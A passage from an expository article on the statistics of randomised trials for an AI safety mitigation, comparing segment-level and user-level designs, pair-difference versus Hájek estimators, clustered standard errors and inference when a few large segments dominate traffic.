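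The main drawback of merging segments is that it hides such differences. It reduces precision only slightly. Suppose the developer merges the 200 smallest segments, which hold about 10% of users, into one stratum. If half of those users are in segments with a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 and half are in segments with a rate of 50 per 100,000, the overall standard error rises by less than one part in 100,000. If the outcome is refusals, with rates of 10% and 50% in the two halves, it rises by about 1.2%.

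The developer also gives up separate estimates for the merged segments, but the smallest ones have only one or two harmed users each, too few to estimate an effect. The developer can still keep the original segment labels in the data and use them to look for large problems, such as a segment where the mitigation blocks nearly every request.

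## When whole segments are randomised, which average effect is estimated?

In the segment-level design, the analyst has 400 harm rates to compare, one per segment. Because the segments differ greatly in size, averaging over them can estimate either of two different effects, and a popular method for analysing paired segments estimates neither.

### One vote per segment, or one per user

Let *S* be the number of segments, *N<sub>s</sub>* the number of users in segment *s*, and *τ<sub>s</sub>* the average effect on those users. The average effect over segments and the average effect over users are

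$$\tau_{\text{seg}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\tau_s,\qquad \tau_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}N_s\tau_s.$$

The user average is the average treatment effect that the user-level design estimates. The two averages agree if all segments are the same size or if the effect is the same everywhere. In general they differ by the covariance between size and effect, divided by the mean segment size:

$$\tau_{\text{user}}-\tau_{\text{seg}}=\frac{1}{\bar N}\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (N_s-\bar N)(\tau_s-\tau_{\text{seg}}).$$

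Suppose the mitigation is a classifier trained mostly on the languages of the ten largest segments. In those segments it prevents 12 harms per 100,000 users. In the other 390 it mostly misfires, replacing helpful replies with abrupt refusals, and adds 2 harms per 100,000. The ten largest segments hold 45% of users, so the user average is −4.2 per 100,000, or about 420 fewer people harmed. The segment average is +1.7 per 100,000, because 390 of the 400 segments are worse off.

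*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with schools. Half the schools have 40 pupils, who each gain one point from a programme, and half have 10 pupils, who each lose two. The average school loses half a point, but the average pupil gains 0.4 points.

The developer should choose between the two averages before the trial, as with the choice of strata. In a safety trial, the developer usually wants to know how many people the mitigation protects, which requires the user average. The segment average makes more sense if each segment is a business customer that will decide whether to keep the mitigation, and the developer wants to know how the typical customer would fare.

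### How the sample of graded users changes the answer

An analyst can also choose between the two averages by accident when graders check only some of the users. If graders check 1,000 users from every segment, pooling the results gives the segment average, because each segment counts equally. If they check 1% of the users in every segment, pooling gives the user average.

Many sampling plans fall between these. Suppose the graders check 1% of the users in each segment, up to 2,000 per segment, to save money. The cap affects the seven largest segments, and the share of graded users who come from the ten largest falls from 45% to 26%. With the classifier above, the pooled estimate would centre on −1.6 per 100,000, an average effect that does not correspond to any population of interest. Weighting each graded user by the number of users in the segment divided by the number graded there corrects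 this.

Bugni and colleagues found that economists often leave unclear which average effect they are estimating. They surveyed all 15 articles with cluster-randomised experiments published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* from 2018 to 2022. In as many as a third of the experiments, the combination of analysis and sampling plan might not recover either average. Twelve of the articles didn't discuss weighting, though some of them may not have needed to.

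They also reanalysed an experiment that randomised 37 clinics in Misiones, Argentina. For eight months, 18 of the clinics received triple the usual payment for each first prenatal visit before week 13 of pregnancy. First visits came 0.01 weeks earlier when averaged over clinics (standard error 0.95) and 1.39 weeks earlier when averaged over patients (standard error 0.66). An official would probably have dropped the scheme based on the clinic average, but might have extended it based on the patient average. With so few clinics and such large standard errors, chance could account for part of the gap. But both estimates were close to zero in the months before the scheme began, which fits the view that larger clinics responded more.

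### Why averaging the differences within pairs can go wrong

A developer with only 400 segments to randomise has good reason to pair them. The developer might match two segments with the same language and product, then toss a coin to decide which one gets the mitigation. The obvious analysis is to average the within-pair differences in harm rates, weighting each pair by its number of users. This is the stratified estimator with pairs as strata. Imai, King and Nall recommended this weighting in 2009 for trials that randomise whole groups.

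In *Robust Design-Based Estimation and Inference for Stratified Randomized Trials* (2024), Wang and Hansen prove that this estimator can converge to the wrong value even if the developer randomises perfectly and the trial has thousands of pairs. A single example pair illustrates why. The larger segment has 300,000 users and the smaller has 100,000. Both have a harm rate of 40 per 100,000 without the mitigation. The mitigation lowers that rate by 10 per 100,000 in the larger segment and by 30 per 100,000 in the smaller.

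| Coin toss treats | Treated harm rate | Control harm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger segment | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Smaller segment | 10 | 40 | −30 |

The two results are equally likely, so the difference averages −20. But treating everybody would prevent 30 harms in each segment, or 60 among 400,000 users, so the true user average is −15. The estimate is off because both segments count equally, although one has three times as many users. Weighting the pair by its 400,000 users doesn't help, because the segments still count equally within the pair.

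Equal baselines keep the table simple but aren't essential. If the baselines differ, the difference between them raises the estimate under one toss and lowers it by the same amount under the other, so the average over the two tosses is still (*τ*<sub>1</sub> + *τ*<sub>2</sub>)/2. Subtracting this from the user average for the pair gives

$$\frac{N_1\tau_1+N_2\tau_2}{N_1+N_2}-\frac{\tau_1+\tau_2}{2}=\frac{(N_1-N_2)(\tau_1-\tau_2)}{2(N_1+N_2)}.$$

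For a whole trial, the gap is the average of this expression over pairs, weighted by their users. Wang and Hansen write it as a covariance between size and effect within pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\sum_{s\in b}(N_s-\bar N_b)(\tau_s-\bar\tau_b).$$

Here *b* runs over the pairs, and the barred terms are the simple averages of the two sizes and the two effects in a pair. In the example, the sum is 100,000 × 10 + (−100,000) × (−10), or 2 million. Dividing by 400,000 users gives +5, which is the truth minus the expected estimate, or −15 − (−20). Wang and Hansen call the formula the bias, but bias normally means the estimate minus the truth, which has the opposite sign. By that definition the bias here is −5, so the mitigation looks better than it is.

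Adding pairs doesn't shrink the gap. With 100 identical pairs, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.0 per 100,000 and would centre on −20, five standard errors from the truth.

The problem doesn't arise in the user-level design, where every unit is one user and so all units are the same size. It also doesn't affect the segment average, which the unweighted mean of the pair differences estimates correctly. Weighting pairs by size awkwardly mixes user and segment weighting, because it weights each pair by its number of users but gives the segments within a pair equal weight.

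Matching segments on size would remove the bias, but close matches are not always available. In the invented example, if the developer pairs the largest segment with the next largest, and so on down the list, most pairs are well matched, but the top pair has 1.52 million users against 761,000. If the effects in that pair alone were −10 and −30, the overall estimate would be off by 0.76 per 100,000. Matching on size also leaves less room to match on language or product.

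#### Pair indicators make it worse

Many analysts instead run a fixed-effects regression, which includes an indicator for each pair. It has the same fault within each pair, and a second fault because it uses Mantel-Haenszel weights, which are smaller for strata split unevenly between the arms.

A pair of segments with 300,000 and 100,000 users gets a weight of 75,000, while a pair with 200,000 in each gets 100,000, although both pairs contain 400,000 users. If the mitigation works differently in unevenly matched pairs, the regression gives those pairs too little influence.

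### The Hájek estimator

Estimating overall harm rates instead of an effect for each pair solves this problem. The user average is the difference between two such rates, one if everybody had the mitigation and one if nobody did. The Hájek estimator, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, estimates each rate separately and then subtracts one from the other.

To estimate the harm rate with the mitigation, the analyst needs the number of users who would be harmed if every segment had it. This is the sum of *N<sub>s</sub>Y<sub>s</sub>*(1), where *N<sub>s</sub>* is the number of users in segment *s* and *Y<sub>s</sub>*(1) is their harm rate under treatment. The analyst observes this product only for treated segments. If segment *s* has a probability *p<sub>s</sub>* of treatment, the analyst can divide its harmed users by *p<sub>s</sub>* when it is treated and count zero when it isn't. A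 segment with a probability of one half then counts double half the time, which averages to counting once, so the estimated total is correct on average.

Dividing that total by the known number of users gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It has no bias, but it is noisy, because the total rises whenever the coin happens to put large segments in the treatment arm. The Hájek estimator divides instead by the number of users estimated in the same way:

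$$\hat\tau_H=\frac{\sum_{s\in t}N_sY_s/p_s}{\sum_{s\in t}N_s/p_s}-\frac{\sum_{s\in c}N_sY_s/(1-p_s)}{\sum_{s\in c}N_s/(1-p_s)}.$$

The letters *t* and *c* stand for the treated and control segments, and *Y<sub>s</sub>* is the observed harm rate. An unlucky draw now inflates the numerator and denominator of each fraction together, so much of the error cancels.

When segments are randomised in pairs, each has a one-half probability of treatment, so the weights cancel. The estimator is then the harm rate among all treated users minus the rate among all control users. Pooling users this way was misleading in the unequal rollout, but the inverse-probability weights correct for this when the treated share varies.

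Suppose there are 100 pairs like the one above, and coin flips assign the mitigation to the larger segment in 50 of them. The treatment arm then has 15 million users in large segments, with 4,500 harmed, and 5 million in small segments, with 500 harmed. Its overall rate is 5,000 in 20 million, or 25 per 100,000. The control rate is 40 per 100,000, so the estimate is −15, the correct value. If the coin flips instead assigned the mitigation to the larger segment in 60 pairs, the Hájek estimate would be −13.6 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate −7.

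The Hájek estimator also has some bias. With a single pair it equals the pair difference, so it too averages −20. But its bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of segments. In this example the bias is about −0.4 with ten pairs and −0.04 with 100, whereas the bias of the averaged pair differences stays at −5.

### A test on a child-nutrition trial

Wang and Hansen apply these estimators to OSNAP (Out of School Nutrition and Physical Activity), a 2011 trial in Boston that encouraged children to drink water. The researchers paired 20 after-school sites and gave the programme to one site in each pair. The sites had 31 to 320 children, and one pair matched a site of 110 with one of 320. The outcome was the change in ounces of water served per child per day. The Hájek estimate was 0.058 ounces, with a standard error of 0.015, and weighting the pair differences by size gave about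 0.05.

We can't tell from the real data which estimate is closer to the true effect, so Wang and Hansen built a version of the data in which that effect is known. Following a model in the original study, they assumed that the programme adds 3.6 ounces to each site's total, however many children attend. The effect per child is therefore smaller at larger sites, with a correlation of −0.78 between site size and effect. The true average over the 1,448 children is 0.050 ounces.

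They calculated each estimator for all 1,024 possible assignments of the ten pairs. They then copied every pair 100 times and simulated 10,000 random assignments of the resulting 1,000 pairs. The table gives the root mean squared error, which combines an estimator's bias with its spread across assignments.

| Estimator | Error with 10 pairs | Bias with 1,000 pairs | Error with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
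| Hájek | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.0008 |
| Pair differences, weighted by size | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.0036 |
| Fixed-effects regression | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.0060 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.0013 |

With ten pairs, the choice of estimator matters only moderately, because random variation is larger than the bias. With 1,000 pairs, the variation is about ten times smaller but the bias hasn't shrunk, so the fixed-effects regression has more than seven times the error of the Hájek estimator. The results also confirm the sign of the covariance formula, which gives −0.0034 for the OSNAP sites, where the simulated bias of the size-weighted pair differences is +0.003.

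Wang and Hansen chose an effect strongly tied to size, so their simulation shows how large the bias can be rather than how large it usually is. An AI developer has no reason to expect a mitigation to prevent the same number of harms in a small segment as in a huge one. The developer may still reasonably expect some link between effect and size, because large segments tend to be in the languages that developers use most to train and test their classifiers.

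### Where the other estimators do as well or better

In a broader set of simulations, Wang and Hansen varied the sizes of clusters and strata and compared a constant effect with one that grows with cluster size. They conclude that no estimator wins everywhere. The errors printed in their supplement are too large for biased estimators, because the calculation adds the bias to the variance without squaring it. Squaring the bias gives these figures:

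| Simulated trial | Hájek | Weighted by stratum size | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unequal pairs, effect grows with size | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 50 unequal pairs, effect grows with size | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10 unequal pairs, constant effect | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50 unequal pairs, constant effect | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50 pairs matched on size, effect grows with size | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
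| 2 strata of 10 unequal clusters, effect grows with size | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Wang and Hansen describe the alternatives' advantage over the Hájek estimator as small when effects are constant. That is true with 50 pairs, but with ten pairs the Hájek estimator's error is nearly 50% larger than the alternatives' in the corrected figures.

Comparing segments within pairs cancels differences between pairs, but the Hájek estimator cancels them only partly when the segments in a pair differ in size. Suppose a mitigation has no effect and is tested in two pairs, each with 300,000 users in one segment and 100,000 in the other. The harm rate is 80 per 100,000 in both segments of one pair and 20 per 100,000 in both segments of the other. If the large segment of the high-risk pair and the small segment of the low-risk pair are randomly assigned to treatment, the treated rate is 65 and the control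 rate is 35. The Hájek estimate is then +30 per 100,000, although the difference within each pair is zero. Over many pairs these chance imbalances cancel, so they add noise but not bias.

The developer can reduce this noise by adjusting for each segment's harm rate before the trial. Wang and Hansen show that the Hájek estimator still targets the user average after such an adjustment. Pairing segments by size as well as risk also reduces the noise.

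Stratum averaging has little bias when strata contain ten or more segments, because each arm of a stratum then has several segments and large ones get closer to their proper weight. In strata of ten clusters matched on size, with a constant effect, Horvitz–Thompson has the smallest error, at 0.36 against 0.51 for Hájek.

For a trial of 200 pairs of segments, the Hájek estimator is probably the best default. Wang and Hansen suggest checking it against the estimate from size-weighted pair differences, since a large gap between the two is a sign that size and effect vary together within pairs.

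### Can a better standard error rescue the pair differences?

Economists had already found a problem with the usual analysis of paired trials, but they attributed it to the standard error. Group-randomised trials usually use "clustered" standard errors, a calculation that adds up the errors within each cluster and then squares each total. This allows for similarities among people in the same cluster but treats different clusters as independent.

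The analyst has to decide what counts as a cluster. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) argue that it should be the whole pair of segments, because the two assignments aren't independent when giving one segment the mitigation means the other doesn't get it.

The size of the mistake is easy to work out when segments are equally large. Let *d<sub>b</sub>* be the difference in pair *b* and *d̄* the average difference. After fitting an indicator for each pair, the regression leaves an error of *e* = (*d<sub>b</sub>* − *d̄*)/2 for the treated segment and −*e* for its control. The regression codes treatment as +½ and −½ around the pair's mean, so each segment contributes *e*/2 to the total that determines the variance. Clustering by segment squares the two contributions separately:

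$$\left(\frac e2\right)^2+\left(\frac e2\right)^2=\frac{e^2}{2}.$$

Clustering by pair adds them first:

$$\left(\frac e2+\frac e2\right)^2=e^2.$$

The variance from clustering by segment is therefore exactly half the variance from clustering by pair. In effect, the software counts the evidence from each pair twice. If the mitigation has no effect and there are many pairs, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 16.5%. When the segments in a pair differ in size, the ratio of the two variances is between one half and five ninths, provided neither segment has more than twice as many users as the other.

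This mistake was close to universal. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found nine paired experiments, of which eight clustered by unit of randomisation and one didn't cluster at all. They reran 372 regressions that had pair indicators, and clustering by pair reduced the number with a significant effect from the original 162 to 109. Small strata cause a milder version of the problem, with false-positive rates of 8.0% for strata of five units and 6.6% for strata of ten.

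If the regression has no pair indicators, clustering by segment instead tends to make the standard error too large, because it does not account for the precision gained from pairing. In 54 such regressions, clustering by pair raised the number of significant results from 31 to 36.

Wang and Hansen reply that no choice of standard error can correct an estimate centred on the wrong number. Suppose each pair has 300,000 users in the larger segment and 100,000 in the smaller, as before, and a mitigation changes harms by −10 per 100,000 users in the larger segment and +30 in the smaller. It prevents 30 harms in the larger segment and causes 30 in the smaller, so the average effect per user is zero. The pair differences, however, average +10. With 100 pairs, clustering by pair gives a standard error of 2, so the typical estimate is five standard errors above zero. The developer would almost certainly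 conclude that the mitigation increases harm overall.

Both arguments are correct because they concern different failures. If the mitigation does nothing in any segment, its effect does not covary with segment size, and clustering by pair corrects the false-positive rate. If it helps some segments and hurts others, the estimate itself may be wrong. A developer should expect the second situation often enough to want protection against both failures.

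The two remedies fit together. Without pair indicators, the regression that de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar study gives the Hájek estimate, and they recommend clustering by pair for that regression too. Wang and Hansen's own standard error is nearly the same thing. For each segment, the analyst calculates an excess, *E<sub>s</sub>*, which is the number of harmed users beyond what the average rate in that segment's arm would predict. For a trial in pairs, the formula is

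$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{4}{N^2}\sum_b\left(E_{t,b}-E_{c,b}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example of 100 pairs with effects of −10 and −30, the average rates are 25 per 100,000 with the mitigation and 40 without it. A treated large segment has 90 harmed users, compared with 75 at the average rate, so its excess is +15, while a treated small segment has 10 rather than 25, an excess of −15. Control segments have an excess of zero. The formula gives a standard error of 0.75 per 100,000, smaller than the 1.0 for the pair differences. The estimate is centred almost exactly on −15.

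For strata with at least two segments in each arm, Wang and Hansen instead apply Neyman's formula to the excesses. A trial can include both kinds of strata. In large trials the variance estimate is conservative, as long as a few segments don't dominate the traffic.

If the developer sorts its segments into a few large strata, it can also use the standard error of Bugni and colleagues, which corrects for the fact that ordinary clustered standard errors are usually too large after stratification. In their simulations with 100 or 5,000 clusters in ten strata, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value between 93% and 97% of the time. Their theory does not cover pairs, and it assumes the clusters are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption fits schools in a state better than a developer's complete list of 400 segments.

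## How much evidence is left when a few segments carry most of the traffic?

In the segment-level design, the invented trial has 400 units of very unequal weight. One coin toss assigns 1.52 million users to an arm, while another assigns only 3,800. The trial therefore provides much less evidence than 400 segments of equal size would, and its confidence intervals may miss the true effect far more than 5% of the time.

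### The effective number of segments

Survey statisticians count unequal units with Kish's effective sample size. For segments with *N<sub>s</sub>* users each, the effective number is

$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_s N_s\right)^2}{\sum_s N_s^2}.$$

This gives 400 for 400 equal segments, about 1 if one segment has nearly all the users, and about 26 in the invented example.

Adding small segments barely raises the effective number. As long as the largest segment holds 15% of users, the effective number can't exceed about 43, however many other segments there are. With 4,000 segments under the same 1/k rule, the largest would still hold 11% of users, and the effective number would be only about 48.

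The effective number largely determines the standard error. Suppose harm rates vary between segments with a standard deviation of σ, whatever the segments' sizes. If a segment has a share *w* of all users and a harm rate δ above average, it raises the Hájek estimate (the difference between the arms' overall harm rates) by about 2*w*δ when treated, and lowers it by as much when not. With half the segments treated, adding up the variances of all the tosses gives

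$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

If σ is 10 per 100,000, the standard error is 3.9 per 100,000, compared with 1.0 for 400 equal segments. Under the 1/k rule, the developer would need nearly 80 billion segments to reduce the standard error to 1.0.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in terms of users. Let *m̃* be the size of the segment that the average user belongs to, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same segment. Randomising whole segments then multiplies the variance by

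$$1+(\tilde m-1)\rho.$$

The average segment has 25,000 users, but the average user belongs to a segment of about 380,000. With σ at 10 and a harm rate of 30 per 100,000, ρ is 1 in 30,000, but the variance is 13.7 times what it would be if users were randomised one by one. The trial's 10 million users therefore give about as much information as 730,000 individually randomised users. The formula assumes that a segment's size is unrelated to its outcomes.

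Uneven traffic matters much less if the segments are alike. With σ at 1 instead of 10, the variance rises by only about 13%, because most of the noise then comes from which users happen to encounter harm. The developer could use past data on each segment's harm rate to determine which case applies.

### When does one segment dominate?

Wang and Hansen require the effective number to grow without limit as the number of strata grows. The 1/k rule meets this condition, with an effective number of 26 for 400 segments, 48 for 4,000 and 76 for 40,000. The estimate would therefore approach the true effect as segments are added, but extremely slowly.

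The estimate follows a normal distribution only if no single segment supplies a large part of its variance. Under the 1/k rule, the largest segment accounts for 61% of the sum of squared sizes, and adding more segments hardly changes this share. A growing effective number is not enough on its own to ensure normality, for which Wang and Hansen have separate conditions.

Bugni and colleagues treat the segments as a random sample from a larger population and require the average squared segment size in that population to be finite. Any real list of 400 segments has a finite average, so the condition concerns how quickly segments become rarer in the population as their size increases.

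Statisticians describe this with a tail exponent, α. If the *k*-th largest segment has a size proportional to *k*<sup>−1/α</sup>, its squared size is proportional to *k*<sup>−2/α</sup>. When α is below 2, the sum of these squares stays bounded as segments are added, so the largest segment's share of the sum does not shrink toward zero. The 1/k rule is the case α = 1, which economists call Zipf's law and often find in the sizes of cities. In the borderline case, α = 2, 400 segments would count as about 226, and 4,000 as about 1,760.

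Such uneven clusters are common in economics. *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) estimates a tail exponent of 1.76 for the sizes of the state samples in a US survey with 4,808 men, 629 of them in California. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) shows that, under its assumptions, the usual test statistic approaches a normal distribution only if the largest cluster's contribution becomes negligible.

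They tested this condition in 31 articles from two leading economics journals and rejected it in 24. That figure may overstate the problem, because an article counted as failing if even one of its regressions did. They also report how many articles had a large ratio of the biggest cluster's squared size to the total sample size, which theorists often assume shrinks to zero. This ratio is a poor check for a developer because it can be large even when no segment dominates. It is about 232,000 in the invented example, but it would still be 62.5 with 400 equal segments. The largest segment's share of the sum of squares is more informative.

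### How far does coverage fall?

Chiang and colleagues simulated trials with 50 clusters, ten of them treated, and varied how uneven the clusters were. These are the shares of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true effect:

| Tail exponent | Each person counts equally, usual clustered errors | Each person counts equally, jackknife errors | Each cluster counts equally, usual clustered errors |
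|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (least uneven) | 90.5% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| 1 (the 1/k rule) | 72.8% | 89.4% | 92.7% |

The jackknife recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and bases the standard error on how much the estimate changes. It helps considerably here, but Chiang and colleagues prove that the jackknife and two popular bootstrap methods are unreliable when the tail exponent is below 2, even with a huge number of clusters.

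These simulations had other difficulties too, because only a fifth of the clusters were treated and outcomes in those clusters had five times the standard deviation of outcomes in the others. A trial that treats half of 400 segments should do better than 72.8%, but the drop from 90.5% comes from uneven sizes alone.

#### When the evidence is in the other arm

The worst failures happen when the largest segment looks ordinary in one arm and unusual in the other. Suppose every segment has a harm rate of 30 per 100,000 without the mitigation. A classifier trained mainly on the largest segment's language prevents 25 of those 30 harms there and none anywhere else. The true average effect over users is −3.8 per 100,000. Typical results would be:

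| Arm of the largest segment | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | −6.6 | 5.8 | −18 to +5 |
| Control | 0 | 1.1 | −2.2 to +2.2 |

If the largest segment is in the control arm, nothing in the data shows that the classifier would have worked there. All the segments then look alike, so the standard error is small and the interval usually misses −3.8. Overall coverage is only a little over 50%.

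Chen, Kiesel and Woody (2026), in *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome*, calculate how low confidence interval coverage can fall. They study trials that randomise units without strata, but their results should apply roughly to segments if each segment's outcome is its number of harmed users minus the number expected at the average rate. With one dominant unit, coverage can fall to the share of units in the smaller arm, so it could be 20% if only 20% of segments are treated. With equal arms, coverage in large trials can't fall below about 42%, or about 84% if each unit deviates from the average by the same amount with and without treatment.

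They also simulated trials of 4,000 units whose outcomes had a tail exponent of 1.2. For each setting they created 200 sets of units and assigned each set 1,000 times. The table shows average coverage, with the worst set in brackets:

| Each unit's deviations with and without treatment | Half treated | One fifth treated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 97.3% (93.3%) | 97.2% (90.7%) |
| Within a factor of two of each other | 96.7% (93.4%) | 96.0% (68.5%) |
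| Unrelated | 88.6% (48.3%) | 87.9% (18.0%) |

The middle row is probably the closest match for most mitigations, because a segment with unusually high harm is likely to stay above average even if the mitigation works. But the classifier example belongs with the bottom row, and developers often can't tell in advance which kind of mitigation they have.

The results were milder with real data. In a US health-insurance experiment, one person accounted for about a third of the variation in medical spending. Chen and colleagues filled in everyone's missing outcome by assuming a constant treatment effect, then redrew the assignments 100,000 times. Coverage was 95.4% with half the people treated and 93.7% with a fifth treated. A developer with a few dominant segments therefore has good reason to keep the arms equal, even though a cautious rollout normally starts with a small treated share.

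#### Measuring the largest segment against a fair average

A large segment also shifts the average it is compared with. Suppose the mitigation does nothing, and the largest segment has a harm rate 40 per 100,000 above all the others. If it is treated along with half the remaining users, it makes up 26% of the treatment arm and raises that arm's average by 10.6. The segment is then 29.4 above the arm's average but 33.9 above the average for all users. The usual formula uses the smaller gap, so it underestimates the segment's contribution to the variance by about a quarter.

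Wang and Hansen's score-based interval reduces this problem. For each possible value of the effect, the analyst assumes that value is true, combines both arms to work out the average harm rates it implies, and calculates the standard error around those rates. The interval contains every value that the resulting test doesn't reject. When the tested value is zero, the segment above counts as 33.9 above average, as it should.

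In these simulations, ordinary intervals (the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error) covered the true effect too rarely in small trials with unequal arms, such as two strata of ten clusters with two clusters treated in each stratum. Score-based intervals covered it about 95% of the time when the effect was the same in every cluster, and only slightly less often when it varied. With 50 small strata, all the methods did well.

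However, Wang and Hansen drew their cluster sizes from a gamma distribution, in which very large clusters are much rarer than under the 1/k rule. Their results support score-based intervals for small or unbalanced trials, but don't show that the intervals remain reliable when one segment dominates. In the classifier example, a score-based interval would also usually miss the true effect when the largest segment is in the control arm.

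A sharper variance formula doesn't solve the problem either. *The Exact Variance of the Average Treatment Effect Estimator* (Fang and Ridder, 2025) derives an upper bound on the variance that is as tight as the observable information allows. In the paper's simulations, confidence intervals based on this bound were valid and usually narrower than those from clustered standard errors. But the intervals still require the estimate to be approximately normally distributed, and a few disproportionately large clusters can prevent that.

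### Pairing segments by past traffic

Pairing neighbours in a list of segments sorted by past traffic makes the arms more equal in size. If a separate coin toss assigned each of the 400 segments to an arm, the arms would typically differ by 1.95 million users. With pairing, the typical difference is about 770,000, almost all of it from the top pair.

*Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (Bai, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) proves that matching on size as well as other characteristics never reduces precision in large trials, and often improves it. The proof assumes there are enough clusters to find partners that are close in every respect, and 400 segments may be too few.

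Pairing segments also does little to reduce the dominance of the largest ones. By the same formula, the 200 pairs count as only about 14 equal-sized pairs, because the top pair contains 23% of all users. Bai and colleagues still assume a finite average squared size, so their theory doesn't cover sizes that follow the 1/k rule.

If the largest segment has no good partner, the developer could match it with several smaller ones. *Supergeo Design* (2023) proposes this for advertising experiments across regions. Under the 1/k rule, the second, third and sixth largest segments together have exactly as many users as the largest, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. But the arms of 30% of all users then depend on a single coin toss.

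Finding the best groups is also computationally hard. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025) reports that the original method took weeks for 210 US market areas. It also warns against the simpler option of dropping badly matched units, which shrinks the sample and can bias the estimated average effect if those units respond differently. In the invented example, dropping the largest segment would leave no evidence about 15% of users.

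### Splitting a large segment

The developer could also divide a large segment along a natural boundary, such as regions within a country, and randomise the pieces separately. Splitting the largest segment into four equal regions would raise the effective number from 26 to 48. Dividing the ten largest into 37 pieces, none bigger than the eleventh-largest segment, would raise it to about 131.

Regions of the same country should also pair well, because they tend to share a language, laws and news. But each region needs its own random assignment. If the whole country gets one assignment and the analyst treats its regions as separate clusters, the trial contains no more evidence than before, and the standard error will probably be too small.

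Splitting a large segment by region works only if the developer can switch the mitigation on by region and users in one region have little influence on those in another. A family chat or a company with offices in several regions can spread that influence between regions. Users also travel, so the developer should assign each account to a region before the trial and keep it there.

### Randomising users in the largest segments

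In a mixed design, the developer randomises individual users inside the largest segments and whole segments elsewhere. Setting aside the ten largest of 400 segments leaves 390 and raises the effective number from 26 to about 143. The largest remaining segment accounts for 9% of the sum of squared sizes, compared with 61% for the largest of the original 400.

The ten largest segments contain 44.6% of all users. The developer analyses them with the stratified estimator, analyses the other 390 with the Hájek estimator, and averages the two results according to their shares of users:

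$$\hat\tau=0.446\,\hat\tau_{\text{users}}+0.554\,\hat\tau_{\text{segments}}.$$

The two parts have separate random draws, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=0.446^2\,\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{users}}+0.554^2\,\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{segments}}.$$

Suppose the first part gives −7.0 per 100,000 with a standard error of 1.56, and the second gives −5.2 with a standard error of 2.18. The combined estimate is −6.0 with a standard error of 1.39, so the 95% interval runs from about −8.7 to −3.3.

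Weighting by precision would be a mistake. It would give the ten largest segments 66% of the weight instead of 45% and move the estimate to −6.4. If the mitigation really works better in large segments, that estimate would overstate its benefit to the average user.

The developer doesn't need to randomise users in many segments to gain most of the benefit. This table assumes equal arms, harm rates that average 30 per 100,000 without the mitigation and 24 with it, and a standard deviation of 10 between segments:

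| Largest segments in which users are randomised | Share of all users | Effective number of the other segments | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 15% | 48 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 28% | 80 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 45% | 143 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 55% | 191 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 68% | 248 | 1.1 |
| All 400 | 100% | – | 1.0 |

The mixed design also solves the problem in the classifier example, because the largest segment always has users in both arms. The developer would see that the classifier works there, however the other segments are assigned.

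Randomising by user in the largest segments requires a mitigation that can differ between users in the same segment. That may often be possible, since a chatbot's largest segments are likely to be consumer traffic, while demands for one policy across an organisation come from business customers. If users influence each other, however, the user-level and segment-level parts of the trial measure slightly different effects. The user-level part compares people within a segment where only half have the mitigation, while the segment-level part compares segments where everyone or no one has it. The developer should report both estimates as well as the combined one, and should use past traffic to choose the large segments before the trial.

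This is probably the best solution where it is possible. The developer can still pair the remaining 390 segments by traffic, and the pairs will be much closer in size than the top pair was.

### What can the analyst do if the design is already fixed?

A randomisation test redraws the assignments by the trial's own procedure. It has the correct false-positive rate however uneven the segments are, but only for the hypothesis that the mitigation has no effect on anyone. Bai and colleagues show that, for paired clusters, dividing the estimate by a suitable standard error also makes the test valid for the average effect over users in large trials. In their simulations, this version controlled false positives more reliably than the other methods they tried. But the result for the average effect again assumes that the average squared segment size is finite, so when one segment dominates, the test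 is guaranteed to be valid only for the hypothesis of no effect on anyone.

Chiang and colleagues propose subsampling instead. The analyst draws many random subsets of the clusters, measures how far each subset's estimate is from the full-sample estimate relative to its standard error, and uses the spread of these distances to replace the usual critical value of 1.96. In their simulations with 50 clusters and tail exponents from 1.1 to 2, this gave coverage closer to 95% than the jackknife, a bootstrap or the usual clustered standard errors. Their theory requires an exponent above 1, so it narrowly excludes the 1/k rule.

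When cluster sizes follow Zipf's law, they recommend giving each cluster equal weight so that none dominates. In the invented example, the effective number would be 400 again. The standard error would be about 2.1 per 100,000, down from 4.0 for the user average, even though the smallest segments have only one or two harmed users each.

The segment average measures something different from the user average, and the two had opposite signs in the earlier example of a classifier that helps only the ten largest segments. The simulations couldn't show this difference because the effect was the same in every cluster. A developer should report the segment average alongside the user average and label it clearly, but shouldn't substitute it for the user average just because its interval is more reliable.

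## Can such a trial detect rare harms, overall and in single segments?

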